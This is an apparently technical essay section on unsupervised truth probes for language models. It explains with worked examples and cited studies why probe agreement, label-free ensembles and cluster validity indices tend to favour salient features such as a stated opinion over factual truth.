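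Passing a stability test can even be evidence against a probe tracking truth. Suppose we think a probe is equally likely to track truth or an opinion. If both kinds of probe would pass the test 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability of truth at 50%. But if typos and rewording disrupt truth probes more, so that they pass 60% of the time and opinion probes pass 90%, a pass lowers the probability to 40%. If truth probes pass 60% of the time and opinion probes only 5%, a pass raises it from 50% to 92%.

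### Choosing what to change

The most informative changes therefore disrupt the competing feature but barely affect truth. The table shows how some changes would affect two ideal probes for film reviews, one that tracks the review and one that tracks Alice's opinion.

| Change | Probe for the review | Probe for Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Use another seed | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same |
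| Draw more reviews from the same source | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same |
| Reassign Alice's opinions at random | Answers stay the same | About half the answers change |
| Reverse all of Alice's opinions | Answers stay the same | All the answers change |

The minimal matching distance counts a complete reversal as no change, so the opinion probe would appear perfectly stable under the last change, even though that change looks like the strongest test. Random reassignment avoids this problem because it changes only about half the answers. A researcher can also keep the trained probe fixed and compare its answers directly, without allowing for a change of sign.

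Removing Alice's remark and retraining would also reveal a problem. On Chinchilla, the same methods classified the reviews well when the prompt didn't mention her, so the answers from training with and without the remark would disagree on about half the reviews. The disagreement alone wouldn't show which answers were right. The researcher would also have to judge that Alice's opinion has no bearing on the question.

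Disrupting a competing feature is easy when the researchers planted it themselves. On COPA, the top direction tracked sentiment, which nobody had planted. Paraphrasing the answers would not have removed it, because a paraphrase of a pleasant event is still pleasant. Researchers would have had to suspect that sentiment was the problem, then pair each plausible event with an implausible one that was equally pleasant or unpleasant.

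What a human judge would say is even harder to separate from truth. Translating a statement, rewording it or changing the layer doesn't alter the judge's verdict, because the verdict depends on the statement's meaning, as its truth does. Only a case in which the judge is wrong can separate the two. In the camera example, a researcher could create such a case by secretly tampering with a camera so that the outcome changes while the judge sees the same picture. But the researcher would then know the right answer, and these methods are meant for questions where that answer is missing.

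## When probes agree with one another

Comparing different probes on the same questions can reveal more than rerunning one procedure, which shows only whether its results repeat. If the probes make mistakes independently, we can calculate each one's accuracy from how often they agree, without any labels. Statisticians have used this idea since the 1970s to estimate the error rates of doctors, crowd workers and classifiers. But the calculation measures how accurately each probe detects whatever the probes have in common, which may not be truth.

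### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two probes answer the same yes-or-no questions. Half the right answers are yes, and each probe is equally accurate on both kinds of question. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the right answer, so that a mistake by one probe says nothing about whether the other is mistaken too. Let their accuracies be a₁ and a₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

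A = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives an expression that factors neatly:

2A − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

If a is a probe's accuracy, then 2a − 1 is its edge over guessing, which is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one at chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. Two probes give only one agreement rate, which can't determine both of their edges, but three probes give three agreement rates for three unknown edges.

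| Pair | Agreement rate A | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probes 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Probes 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Probes 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two values in the last column and dividing by the third leaves the square of probe 1's edge: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its edge is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, and both values fit the table exactly. If it is 0.8, the other edges are 0.6 and 0.4, and the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If it is −0.8, all three edges are negative, and the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

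The usual way to resolve the sign ambiguity is to assume that most judges beat chance. That is reasonable for doctors, but a probe trained without labels has an arbitrary sign, so it is as likely to fall below chance as above it. We can reverse any probe that mostly disagrees with the rest, but we still won't know whether the group as a whole is reversed.

The calculation also needs many questions when the probes are weak. If three probes are each 55% accurate, any two would agree on 50.5% of the questions, only half a point more than if they were guessing. With 400 questions, chance alone typically shifts an agreement rate by about 2.5 points, which would hide that difference.

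### The same table from an opinion

Now suppose each question is a film review shown with a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, and the three probes detect her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They identify it correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent errors. Every step of the derivation still works if "the right answer" means "what Alice thinks", so the three pairs of probes agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the reviews, as before.

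The probes' accuracy on the reviews themselves is 50%. Probe 1, for example, matches Alice on 90% of the reviews, and she is right on half of those. It contradicts her on the other 10% and is also right half the time there. The agreement table is the same in both cases, so no calculation based on it can tell them apart.

Between these extremes, the method overstates accuracy. If Alice were right about 80% of the films, the probes' true accuracies would be 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62, but the method would still return 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It recovers how well each probe tracks the hidden variable that accounts for their agreement, but that variable can't be identified from the data.

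### Estimating error rates without the answers

The classic version of this idea comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their model gives each observer a separate rate for each kind of error, such as recording "moderate" when the truth is "severe". They fitted it with expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the observers:

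1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, for example the majority's.
2. Estimate each observer's error rates as if those answers were correct.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose probe 1 of the three probes above answers yes and the other two answer no. Probe 1's answer favours yes by 9 to 1, while the others favour no by 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. The combined odds of yes are 27 to 28, so the two weaker probes narrowly outweigh the strongest one. The best combination of these probes is therefore a simple majority vote, which is right 90.2% of the time. Probe 1 alone is right 90% of the time, so even ideal weights add very little here.

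Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, replaced the repeated estimation with a single calculation. In the example, each value of 2A − 1 is the product of two probes' edges. If we put these values in a square table and fill the diagonal with the squared edges, every entry is the product of two numbers from the list 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. This list is an eigenvector of the table, meaning that multiplying it by the table only rescales it. Its entries rank the probes, and Parisi and colleagues also used them as voting weights. The resulting classifier was usually more accurate than most of the classifiers it combined, but not necessarily more accurate than the best one.

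The general method uses covariances because raw agreement can mislead. Two probes that answer yes to a random 95% of questions agree on 90.5% of them while knowing nothing. The simple formula would give each an accuracy of 95%. The covariance of their answers is zero, which correctly shows that neither tells us anything about the other. If we code the answers as 1 and −1, the covariance of two probes with independent errors is

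(1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)

Here b is the share of questions whose right answer is yes minus the share whose right answer is no. π is a probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on these two kinds of question.

### When probes copy one another's mistakes

These estimates depend heavily on the probes making independent errors. Suppose probes 1 and 2 are both 70% accurate and always give the same answers, while probe 3 is 90% accurate and makes independent errors. The first two agree on every question, and each agrees with probe 3 on 66%. The formula then gives probes 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100% and probe 3 an accuracy of 66%. The most accurate probe gets the lowest estimate because no other probe shares its errors.

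With four probes, we can sometimes detect correlated errors. Let A be the fraction of examples on which two probes agree, and let a probe's edge be twice its accuracy minus 1. If all the errors are independent, 2A − 1 for any pair is the product of the two probes' edges. Multiplying 2A − 1 for probes 1 and 2 by 2A − 1 for probes 3 and 4 then gives the product of all four edges, and pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 must give the same result. If probes 1 and 2 are copies with 70% accuracy and the other two are independent, the first product is more than six times the second.

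*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) presents methods that detect strongly dependent classifiers without labels, re-estimate their accuracies, and combine the classifiers in a way that accounts for the dependence.

Such a test can reveal that a group contains both truth probes and opinion probes, because probes of the same kind agree at a high rate and probes of different kinds agree only at chance. But if all four probes track Alice's opinion with independent errors, they pass perfectly, because a test for dependence can't distinguish them from probes that track the truth with independent errors.

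### Do CCS and principal components agree too much?

CCS and the principal-component probe seem worth comparing because CCS is based on consistency and principal component analysis is based on variance. Farquhar and colleagues found that, in every case they tested, the two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would have. They concluded that the consistency requirement contributes little, and that future methods with other motivations may also give similar answers.

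Excess agreement makes accuracy estimates too high. For example, two methods with 70% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 58% of questions. If they actually agreed on 90%, someone without labels who assumed independent errors and equal accuracy would estimate their accuracy at about 95%.

The result doesn't prove that the two methods use the same feature, because differences in question difficulty can also raise agreement. Suppose two unrelated methods are always right on the easy half of a dataset and guess at random on the hard half. Each is 75% accurate, so the formula for independent errors predicts agreement on 62.5% of the questions. They actually agree on 75%, because they agree on every easy question and on half of the hard ones. Farquhar and colleagues' comparison can't separate this effect from a shared feature.

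The experiment with Alice's stated opinion is stronger evidence of a shared feature, because on Chinchilla, CCS, the principal-component probe and k-means all tracked her opinion. Anyone who took their agreement as independent confirmation would have trusted the wrong answers. The methods apply different calculations to the same activations, so they can all detect whatever is most salient there.

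### Ensembles weighted by consensus

Canavan and colleagues tried combining a large number of weak probes. A search without labels may find several salient features, and they hoped that one of these would be the right one and that an ensemble could make use of it. Their consensus-weighting method works as follows:

1. Take N probes, which are either random directions or the first N principal components of the differences between contrast-pair activations. N is 128 or 256.
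2. Use one of the probes to label the training set.
3. Compare its labels with those of the ensemble so far. Give the probe a weight of 1 if they match on more than half of the examples and −1 if they don't.
4. Add the weighted probe to the ensemble, and repeat with the next one.
5. Score new texts with the weighted sum of all the probes' scores.

The weights only stop the probes from cancelling one another out. Unlike the methods of Dawid and Skene or Parisi and colleagues, this method doesn't estimate how accurate each probe is, so a useless probe counts as much as a good one. The sign of the ensemble is still arbitrary, and Canavan and colleagues chose it with the test labels, as they did for their other unsupervised probes.

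For random probes, this procedure should favour salient features. If one direction accounts for so much of the variation that it largely determines every probe's answers, lining up the answers gives all the probes the same sign along that direction, so their components there add up. Along other directions, the signs stay random and the components mostly cancel. With 128 probes, the components along the salient direction add up to about 102 times their typical size, compared with about 11 times along any other direction. The ensemble would therefore be more sensitive to the salient feature than most of its members.

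Principal components, by contrast, have scores that are uncorrelated on the training data by construction. If the scores also follow a bell curve, each new component agrees with the ensemble so far on almost exactly half of the examples, so its weight is nearly random. Consensus can have a real influence only to the extent that the activations depart from a bell curve.

In the test on political statements, every method except the principal-component ensembles followed political leaning more than factual correctness. This may be because the top component mostly tracked politics and the other components diluted it. In that case, the improvement would come more from mixing components than from their agreement about what is true.

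The advantage of ensembles also didn't carry over to the comments from news sites, where the ensembles did no better than most other methods at separating explicitness from toxicity. Canavan and colleagues found that ensembles helped with some competing features, but no technique was reliable, including an ensemble that weighted its probes by their performance on easy labelled questions.

They also rescaled the probes so that all their scores had the same variance, which would stop a few high-variance directions from dominating the sum. This lowered performance on mathematics problems with a professor's remark attached, so equalizing variance is not a simple way to reduce the influence of salient features.

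### Verifiers that check answers

Label-free weighting has worked much better for other kinds of judge. One way to get a better answer from a language model is to sample many responses and return the one that a verifier, usually another model, scores highest. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined the scores of many verifiers without labels.

An earlier method that assumes independent errors did worse than averaging the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 settings. This fits the example of the copied probes, since the method gives too much weight to verifiers that share mistakes.

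FUSE reduces the dependence before it estimates anything. It turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no verdicts, and the choice of threshold affects how dependent the verdicts are. To measure the dependence, Lee and colleagues take three verifiers, calculate a covariance among all three and divide it by the covariance of two of them. If the errors are independent, this ratio depends only on the third verifier, so it should stay the same whichever two verifiers are paired with the third. They choose thresholds that make the ratio vary as little as possible.

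A large variation proves that the probes are dependent, but dependent probes can also produce a small one. The test would be useless in the balanced setting at the start of this section. If every set of verdicts there is as likely as its exact reverse, the covariance among any three probes is zero, even when the probes are copies of one another.

FUSE then estimates each verifier's error rates, uses them to calculate how likely each response is to be correct, and fits a final scoring rule to those probabilities. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method selected a correct response. The first two rows use 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The third uses 50 from Gemini 3 Pro, and the fourth 50 from a smaller Qwen model.

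| Benchmark | Random response | Average of verifiers | Best single verifier | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.3 | 57.6 | 50.8 | 64.4 |
| MMLU Pro (many academic subjects) | 69.9 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 52.1 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| IMO Shortlist (olympiad mathematics) | 53.3 | 63.8 | 59.7 | 63.8 |

On GPQA Diamond, a rival method with labels for 5% of the questions scored 64.1%, and FUSE did at least as well without any labels. On the olympiad problems, FUSE only matched the plain average, because the verifiers were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent, so better weights could correct little.

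FUSE still relies on most verifiers being better than chance, and Lee and colleagues drop those that don't appear to be. That assumption is plausible for models whose task is to judge whether an answer is correct.

### Panels of language models

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's model to nine small language models with up to 3 billion parameters. In this version, each language model has a single reliability, its probability of answering correctly, and its errors are spread evenly over the other answers the panel proposed. EM estimates the reliabilities from the language models' answers alone.

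On 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice, a majority vote was right 63.0% of the time. The weighted panel, which also used eight sampled answers from each model, reached 76.9%. The same rule with reliabilities estimated from labels reached 76.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant after accounting for variation in the fits. The best single model scored 75.0%. Most of the panel's advantage over that model came from school mathematics, where another member was stronger. On the two largest sets of questions, the panel did no better than its best member.

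The models' errors weren't independent. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than expected by chance, and pairs from different families did so slightly more often than pairs from the same family. When Rozza and colleagues extended their method to allow for shared errors, accuracy fell slightly. The original method can evidently tolerate some dependence between errors when the right answer is still the main influence on the models' answers.

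EM can also fail completely. When the researchers gave each model's evidence less weight during fitting, 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels averaged 15.8% accuracy, far below chance. EM had estimated that every member of these panels was usually wrong, so it favoured the answers with the least support. With a single answer from each of the nine models, an inverted solution like this fitted the data better than the one the researchers used. Their usual starting point happened to lead EM to the more accurate solution despite its worse fit.

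Rozza and colleagues could detect most of these collapses without labels, because the panel's verdicts rarely matched the most common answer. This check works only if the most common answer is usually right, which is another assumption about the judges.

They also proved that, under their model, there is no need to assume that any judge beats chance if questions have at least three possible answers. A good judge concentrates on one answer, while a bad judge's errors spread over several, so reversing a judge no longer produces an equally plausible one. The key term in the proof contains the factor K − 2, where K is the number of possible answers, so it is zero when there are only two. Truth probes choose between two answers, so this result doesn't apply to them.

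### Models that fail in different ways

Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, trained models to find the structure of sentences from a small invented grammar without seeing any correct structures. Their setup is closer to that of CCS probes, because the models in a pool all used the same method and differed only in their seeds. Depending on the seed, a model gave between 1% and 100% of new sentences a grammatically valid structure.

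Kemal and Lieck trained pools of 24 models and ranked the models in each pool by peer agreement, the average share of sentences for which a model produced the same structure as another model. Across 96 models, the rank correlation between peer agreement and validity was 0.863. Kemal and Lieck kept the eight highest-ranked models in each pool and combined their structures piece by piece.

In the weakest pool, selection raised the combined validity from 0.630 to 0.887. In an already strong pool, it lowered validity from 0.969 to 0.867. Averaged over seven pools, validity rose from 0.886 to 0.933, but the combination never beat the best model in its pool, so peer agreement mainly protected against a bad result. Kemal and Lieck chose to keep eight models after seeing scores that used the correct structures. They estimate that choosing the number without those scores would have lowered validity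 by about 0.05 on average.

These models shared their training data and design, so agreement can be informative even between models that have both in common. The method worked because failed models tended to fail in different ways. These models can give an eight-word sentence any of 429 structures, so two that have learned nothing useful will rarely choose the same one. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two probes that both get it wrong always agree.

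Kemal and Lieck gave the selected models equal votes because weighting them by agreement would further favour the models closest to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. The risk of favouring a wrong majority is much greater for truth probes.

### What the majority has learned

The verifiers and language models in these studies were built to judge or answer the researchers' questions. They have different weights and often different training data, so many of their errors have different causes. The most obvious thing they could have in common is the right answer. Probes on one model, by contrast, share its activations, and nothing in their training refers to the right answer. A salient competing feature affects all of them at once.

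A weighted vote can go wrong when the probes detect different things. Suppose three probes detect the sentiment of film reviews and five detect Alice's opinion, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors. Two probes of the same kind agree on 82% of the reviews, and two of different kinds agree on 50%. In the table of 2A − 1, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has equal entries for the five opinion probes and zeros for the three sentiment probes. A spectral method would therefore give no weight to the sentiment probes, whose majority vote is correct on about 97% of the reviews, and its output would almost always match Alice's opinion instead.

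Adding more probes would help only if they were more likely to detect sentiment than Alice's opinion. If training usually finds the opinion, probes trained from new seeds will mostly add to the wrong majority. Probes on different language models would have less in common, but prompts that make Alice's opinion salient to one model may well make it salient to others, as they did for Chinchilla and both versions of T5.

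The agreement table is more useful than a vote based on it. In this example, the probes split cleanly into a group of five and a group of three, which gives a researcher two candidates to investigate. The smaller group is about the films, but a researcher couldn't infer that from its size, because the opinion probes could have been the minority with another prompt or model.

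## Scoring a grouping from the data alone

If five probes follow Alice's opinion and three follow the sentiment of the film reviews, we still need a way to choose between the two sets. Clustering researchers often compare groupings using an internal validity index, a score computed from the data and the grouping alone. A good score means roughly that items in the same group lie close together and that the groups lie far apart. Neither property measures truth, so grouping statements by truth will score best only if true and false statements happen to form tighter or better-separated groups than the alternatives.

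### Four indices

Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022), in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, give formulas for the best-known indices. The silhouette starts from a single item. Let a be its average distance to the other items in its own group, and b its average distance to the items in the nearest other group. The item's silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the index is the average over all items. It is close to 1 when items are much nearer to their own group than to any other, and negative when they are mostly nearer to another group.

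The Caliński-Harabasz index uses squared distances to centres. Let W be the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group, and B the average squared distance from an item's group centre to the centre of the whole dataset. For n items in k groups, the index is

(n − k)/(k − 1) × B/W

A probe always makes two groups, so the first factor is the same for every probe and only the ratio B/W matters. B and W add up to the total variance, which is fixed, so the grouping with the highest ratio has the lowest W. K-means also tries to minimize W, so the two-way split that scores highest on this index is also the best one by the k-means objective.

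For the Davies-Bouldin index, let sᵢ be the average distance from the items of group i to its centre, and m the distance between two centres. With two groups, the index is

(s₁ + s₂)/m

and lower is better. With more groups, it takes the worst such value for each group and averages these.

The Dunn index is the smallest distance between two items in different groups, divided by the largest distance between two items in the same group. A higher index is better.

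Each formula suits a particular kind of group. Caliński-Harabasz favours round groups of similar spread, because it treats distance from the centre the same in every direction. Davies-Bouldin also assumes that each group has a meaningful centre. The silhouette doesn't use centres, but it averages distances over whole groups, so it also favours compact ones. Dunn doesn't require round groups, but it gives a high score only when the empty gap between groups is wide compared with the longest group. A single stray item in the gap can lower the score sharply.

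### Scoring the split by opinion and the split by truth

In the earlier example, items lie at 3 or −3 along one axis, depending on Alice's opinion, and at 1 or −1 along another, depending on the truth. The two features are independent and evenly balanced, and each axis has noise with a variance of 1.

Suppose one probe splits the items perfectly by opinion. Each group's centre lies 3 from the overall centre, so B is 3² = 9. Within each group, the items have a variance of 1 along the opinion axis, from noise, and 2 along the truth axis, from noise and the truth itself. W is therefore 1 + 2 = 3, and the ratio B/W is 9/3 = 3.

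A second probe splits the items perfectly by truth. B is now 1, and W is 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, because the opinion varies freely inside both groups. The ratio is 1/11, or about 0.09. Both probes detect their own feature without error, but the first scores 33 times as high, so the index measures salience in this example.

The other indices rank the two splits the same way. Their values are easiest to work out when the noise is close to zero, which leaves four tight clusters. The last row of the table is for a split by whether Alice's opinion matches the truth.

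| Split | B/W | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin (lower is better) | Dunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By opinion | 9 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 3 |
| By truth | 0.11 | 0.28 | 3 | 0.33 |
| By whether the two match | 0 | 0.21 | infinite | 0.32 |

On the silhouette and Dunn indices, the split by truth scores only slightly better than the third split, which joins clusters at opposite corners of a rectangle. Taking a vote among the indices wouldn't help either, since the split by opinion ranks first on all four.

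With the original noise, rescaling each axis to the same variance makes the gap much smaller, with ratios of 0.82 for the opinion and 0.33 for the truth. The opinion's ratio is still higher because noise makes up half of the variance on the truth axis and only a tenth on the opinion axis.

Real activations also have thousands of dimensions, most of which have little to do with either feature. Adding 1,000 dimensions of noise to the example, each with a variance of 1, lowers the silhouette to about 0.009 for the opinion split and 0.001 for the truth split. Every pair of items is then nearly the same distance apart, so an index computed from whole activation vectors is close to zero even for a perfect split by a strong feature.

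### Scoring each probe along its own axis

To avoid marking down a truth probe for variation that it ignores, we can project the items onto each probe's direction and compute the index from the resulting totals. The opinion then no longer counts against the truth split, and the extra dimensions of noise disappear. The ratios become 9/1 = 9 for the opinion and 1/1 = 1 for the truth, so the opinion still scores higher.

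Scores of this kind depend on the size of the gap relative to the noise along the same axis. Rescaling an axis has no effect, since it changes B and W by the same factor. The truth probe could therefore score higher than the opinion probe if the truth had a smaller gap but proportionally even less noise. If the noise on the truth axis had a standard deviation of 0.1, the truth probe's ratio would be 100, while its score in the full space would still be far below the opinion probe's. But there is no general reason to expect the truth to have less noise relative to its gap. Here, for example, Alice's opinion is written in the prompt, whereas the model has to work out the sentiment of a review.

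The calculation so far also assumes that each probe recovers its feature perfectly. A real probe splits its totals at zero, and with a half-gap of 1 and noise of 1, about 16% of the items fall on the wrong side of the truth split. These errors raise the ratio from 1 to 2.1, because each misplaced item is grouped with others that have similar totals. The index therefore ranks the labelling with 16% errors above the correct one.

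The ratio isn't zero when there are no clusters, either. The table gives its value for several kinds of totals, each split at zero.

| Totals along the probe's axis | B/W |
|---|---|
| Opinion, at 3 or −3 with noise | 9.0 |
| An even spread, with no clusters | 3.0 |
| Truth, at 1 or −1 with noise | 2.1 |
| A single bell curve, with no clusters | 1.8 |
| Truth when the model is undecided on half the questions | 1.0 |

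In the last row, a quarter of the totals are at 1, a quarter are at −1, and the rest are so close to 0 that they fall on either side by chance. A good truth feature might look like this when some questions are too hard for the model, but it scores below a structureless bell curve. An index for two tight groups favors probes that give a definite result on every question, including a probe that checks which word appears in the prompt.

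Imbalance lowers the score too. If 90% of the answers are yes, the truth's variance falls to 0.36 of its balanced value, as calculated earlier, so the ratio for a perfect truth split falls from 1 to 0.36. The ratio for a randomly assigned opinion stays at 9.

The main studies of CCS did not use these indices to choose among trained probes. Burns and colleagues came closest when they searched for directions with two tight clusters. Their search minimises W/(B + W), which is equivalent to maximising B/W along the probe's own axis. In the two-feature example, W/(B + W) is 0.10 for the opinion and 0.32 for the truth, so the search would return the opinion.

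### Perfect scores that mean nothing

Scoring a probe along its own axis creates a new problem, because the researcher can choose the axis to fit the grouping. The counting argument showing that a linear probe can fit any labelling applies here too, in a slightly stronger form. Normalised differences between the texts of N contrast pairs add up to zero. If they are otherwise independent, they span N − 1 dimensions, and a probe can assign them any values that also add up to zero.

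A random labelling can get a perfect score on the training data. Suppose 250 of 600 questions are labelled yes at random. Some probe gives each of those 250 a total of 350 and each of the other 350 a total of −250, so the totals add up to zero, as they must. Every item is then at the centre of its group, so W is zero, B/W is infinite and the average silhouette is 1. This takes only 599 dimensions, fewer than either GPT-J or UnifiedQA has.

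The exact totals no longer hold on new questions. If the activations roughly follow a bell curve along the probe's direction, the ratio falls to about 1.8. Only a score on held-out questions is informative, and its baseline is the score a structureless cloud would get, not zero. As with the CCS loss, testing on held-out questions rules out the random labelling but not the probe for Alice's opinion.

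Computing the score from the probe's probabilities instead of its totals can also inflate it. Suppose the totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so their ratio is 1.8. Multiplying the weights by 10 doesn't change that ratio, but the sigmoid now pushes most outputs close to 0 or 1, and the ratio for the outputs is about 16. The outputs look like two tight groups, even though the activations and answers haven't changed.

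### What the indices prefer when people know the groups

Gagolewski and colleagues asked whether the grouping with the best possible score is a good one. They tested 52 indices, 32 of their own design, on 62 datasets for which experts had supplied reference groupings. For each dataset and index, they started from roughly 100 groupings, some made by clustering algorithms and others at random, and tried to improve each grouping's score by moving one item at a time to another group.

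The search's starting points included the experts' groupings. If an index had scored an expert grouping above all others, the search would have returned it, so a poor match shows that the index scored another grouping higher. The search can miss the highest-scoring grouping, but that can't explain why it moved from the experts' grouping to another.

They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the mean and median over the 62 datasets.

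| Index | Mean match | Median match |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 25 nearest neighbours in the same group | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Dunn | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Caliński-Harabasz | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Silhouette | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Versions of Dunn that compare only near neighbours had the best mean, 0.72. The worst mean, 0.12, came from a version that replaces the distance between groups with the average distance of items from their own centres. Dunn itself tended to succeed or fail completely, scoring 0.01 or less on a quarter of the datasets and matching the experts almost perfectly on at least another quarter. Davies-Bouldin often gave its best scores to groupings with one huge group and a few tiny ones.

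The nearest-neighbour index in the first row did well because it can follow groups of almost any shape, but it doesn't help with the two-feature example. If the four clusters are tight and each has more than 25 items, all of an item's nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster. They stay in the same group as the item whether we split the clusters by opinion, by truth or by whether the two match, so all three splits get a perfect score of 1. The strongest index in the table therefore avoids the bias towards the salient feature, but it leaves the three splits tied, as they were originally.

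Thirteen of the datasets had more than one reference grouping, and an index got full credit for matching any of them. This rule is sensible for clustering, where several groupings can be equally useful, but it would also give full credit to a probe that follows Alice's opinion. In 11 of the 13 datasets, the reference groupings also differed in their number of groups, so the results provide little evidence about choosing between two equally valid two-way splits.

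Expert labels sometimes matched none of the groupings the methods found. On a two-class dataset of sonar readings, the best match by any method was 0.036. Labels of true and false may also match none of the groupings these methods find.

### Comparing groupings of the same size

*Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) tested 26 indices on 16,177 artificial datasets. Researchers mostly use indices to decide how many groups to make, but one part of the study kept that number fixed, as it is for probes. That part used the 12,647 datasets for which eight clustering algorithms produced enough different groupings to compare.

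Simpson and colleagues ranked the candidate groupings by their similarity to the groups that generated the data, then checked whether each index ranked the same grouping first. They also calculated the rank correlation between this ordering and the index's, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. They did this with the correct number of groups and again with 30% too few.

| Index | Best grouping found, correct number | Best grouping found, too few | Rank correlation, correct number | Rank correlation, too few |
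|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-biserial | 59.7% | 54.4% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Silhouette | 55.5% | 34.0% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Caliński-Harabasz | 53.8% | 35.6% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Dunn | 37.4% | 10.8% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 28.6% | 7.9% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| S_Dbw | 12.1% | 1.3% | −0.34 | −0.35 |

Point-biserial came first and S_Dbw last in all four columns. Point-biserial is the correlation, over all pairs of items, between how far apart the two items are and whether they are in different groups. S_Dbw adds a measure of the variance within groups to a measure of how densely items lie midway between the groups' centres, so lower is better. With 30% too many groups, Wemmert-Gancarski was the best index at finding the top grouping, at 42.3%, and S_Dbw was again the worst, at 3.1%.

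If the activations contain four clusters and a probe makes two, the columns for too few groups are more relevant. Most indices found the best grouping much less often in those columns. Point-biserial still performed well, but that doesn't make it a good way to find truth, because in the two-feature example with tight clusters it gives the opinion split 0.96 and the truth split 0.22.

Dunn was the best of the four classic indices in the earlier study but almost useless in this one, probably in large part because the datasets differed. Simpson and colleagues generated only round clusters, many of which overlapped or had stray points around them. Both problems make Dunn much less reliable, because its score depends on the closest pair of items. Its average correlation was −0.25 on datasets with overlapping clusters and 0.47 on datasets with compact clusters. Someone choosing an index for activations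 would need to know which kind of clusters the activations form.

The average correlation was also lower on datasets with more than 25 dimensions than on those with 25 or fewer. It fell from 0.71 to 0.27 for the silhouette and from 0.75 to 0.55 for Caliński-Harabasz. The datasets had at most 200 dimensions, far fewer than the activations of even a small language model.

### Trouble with the reference ranking

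These results depend on judging which of two imperfect groupings is better, which turned out to be difficult. To test this, Simpson and colleagues built groupings whose quality ranking they already knew. In one version, they merged pairs of true clusters, starting with the most similar pairs and then moving on to less similar ones. All the resulting groupings had the same number of groups.

Six of the seven similarity measures behind the reference ranking had almost no correlation with the known order, at −0.06 or −0.07. These measures compare only the labels, so merging two neighbouring clusters lowers the score about as much as merging two distant ones. The seventh, which accounts for distances, had a correlation of 0.45.

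Point-biserial lost its lead in this test. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the seventh measure, which counted three times as much as each of the others in the main test. Part of its success in the main test may therefore have come from the choice of measure. Davies-Bouldin had ranked 24th of 26 at finding the best grouping with the correct number of groups, but it came first when the researchers split true clusters along different axes. Even then, it was right only 30% of the time.

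Simpson and colleagues conclude that neither test is enough alone. They consider five indices reliable for a fixed number of groups because those indices did well in both tests. Only one of the four classic indices, Caliński-Harabasz, is among them. They also advise using several good indices together, because the best choice depends on properties of the data that are hard to observe without labels. This is reasonable when the indices make different mistakes, but in the two-feature example they all make the same mistake.

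### Can any index be right?

There is also a theoretical literature on whether clustering can have general rules at all. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered procedures that take the distances between items and return a grouping. The theorem concerns three properties that seem reasonable:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the grouping.
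- Richness: for every possible grouping, some set of distances leads the procedure to return it.
- Consistency: moving items in the same group closer together, and items in different groups further apart, doesn't change the grouping.

No procedure has all three properties. If one did, then by richness some set of distances, D, would make it put every item in its own group, and another set, E, would make it put at least two items together. Multiplying all the distances in E by a large enough number makes each one exceed the corresponding distance in D. By scale invariance, the two items stay together. But since every item had its own group under D, going from D to the enlarged E only moves items in different groups further apart. By consistency, every item should still be alone, which is a contradiction.

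The theorem doesn't directly limit truth probes, because a procedure that always makes two groups can never return three and so doesn't satisfy richness.

Ackerman and Ben-David argue in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that the impossibility comes largely from applying these properties to procedures instead of scores. For a procedure, consistency requires the original grouping to remain the best one after the items move. But if we move six groups apart so that they form three widely separated pairs, the grouping into six is no worse than before, while a grouping into three may now be better. For a score, consistency requires only that the original grouping not score worse, so other groupings can improve more.

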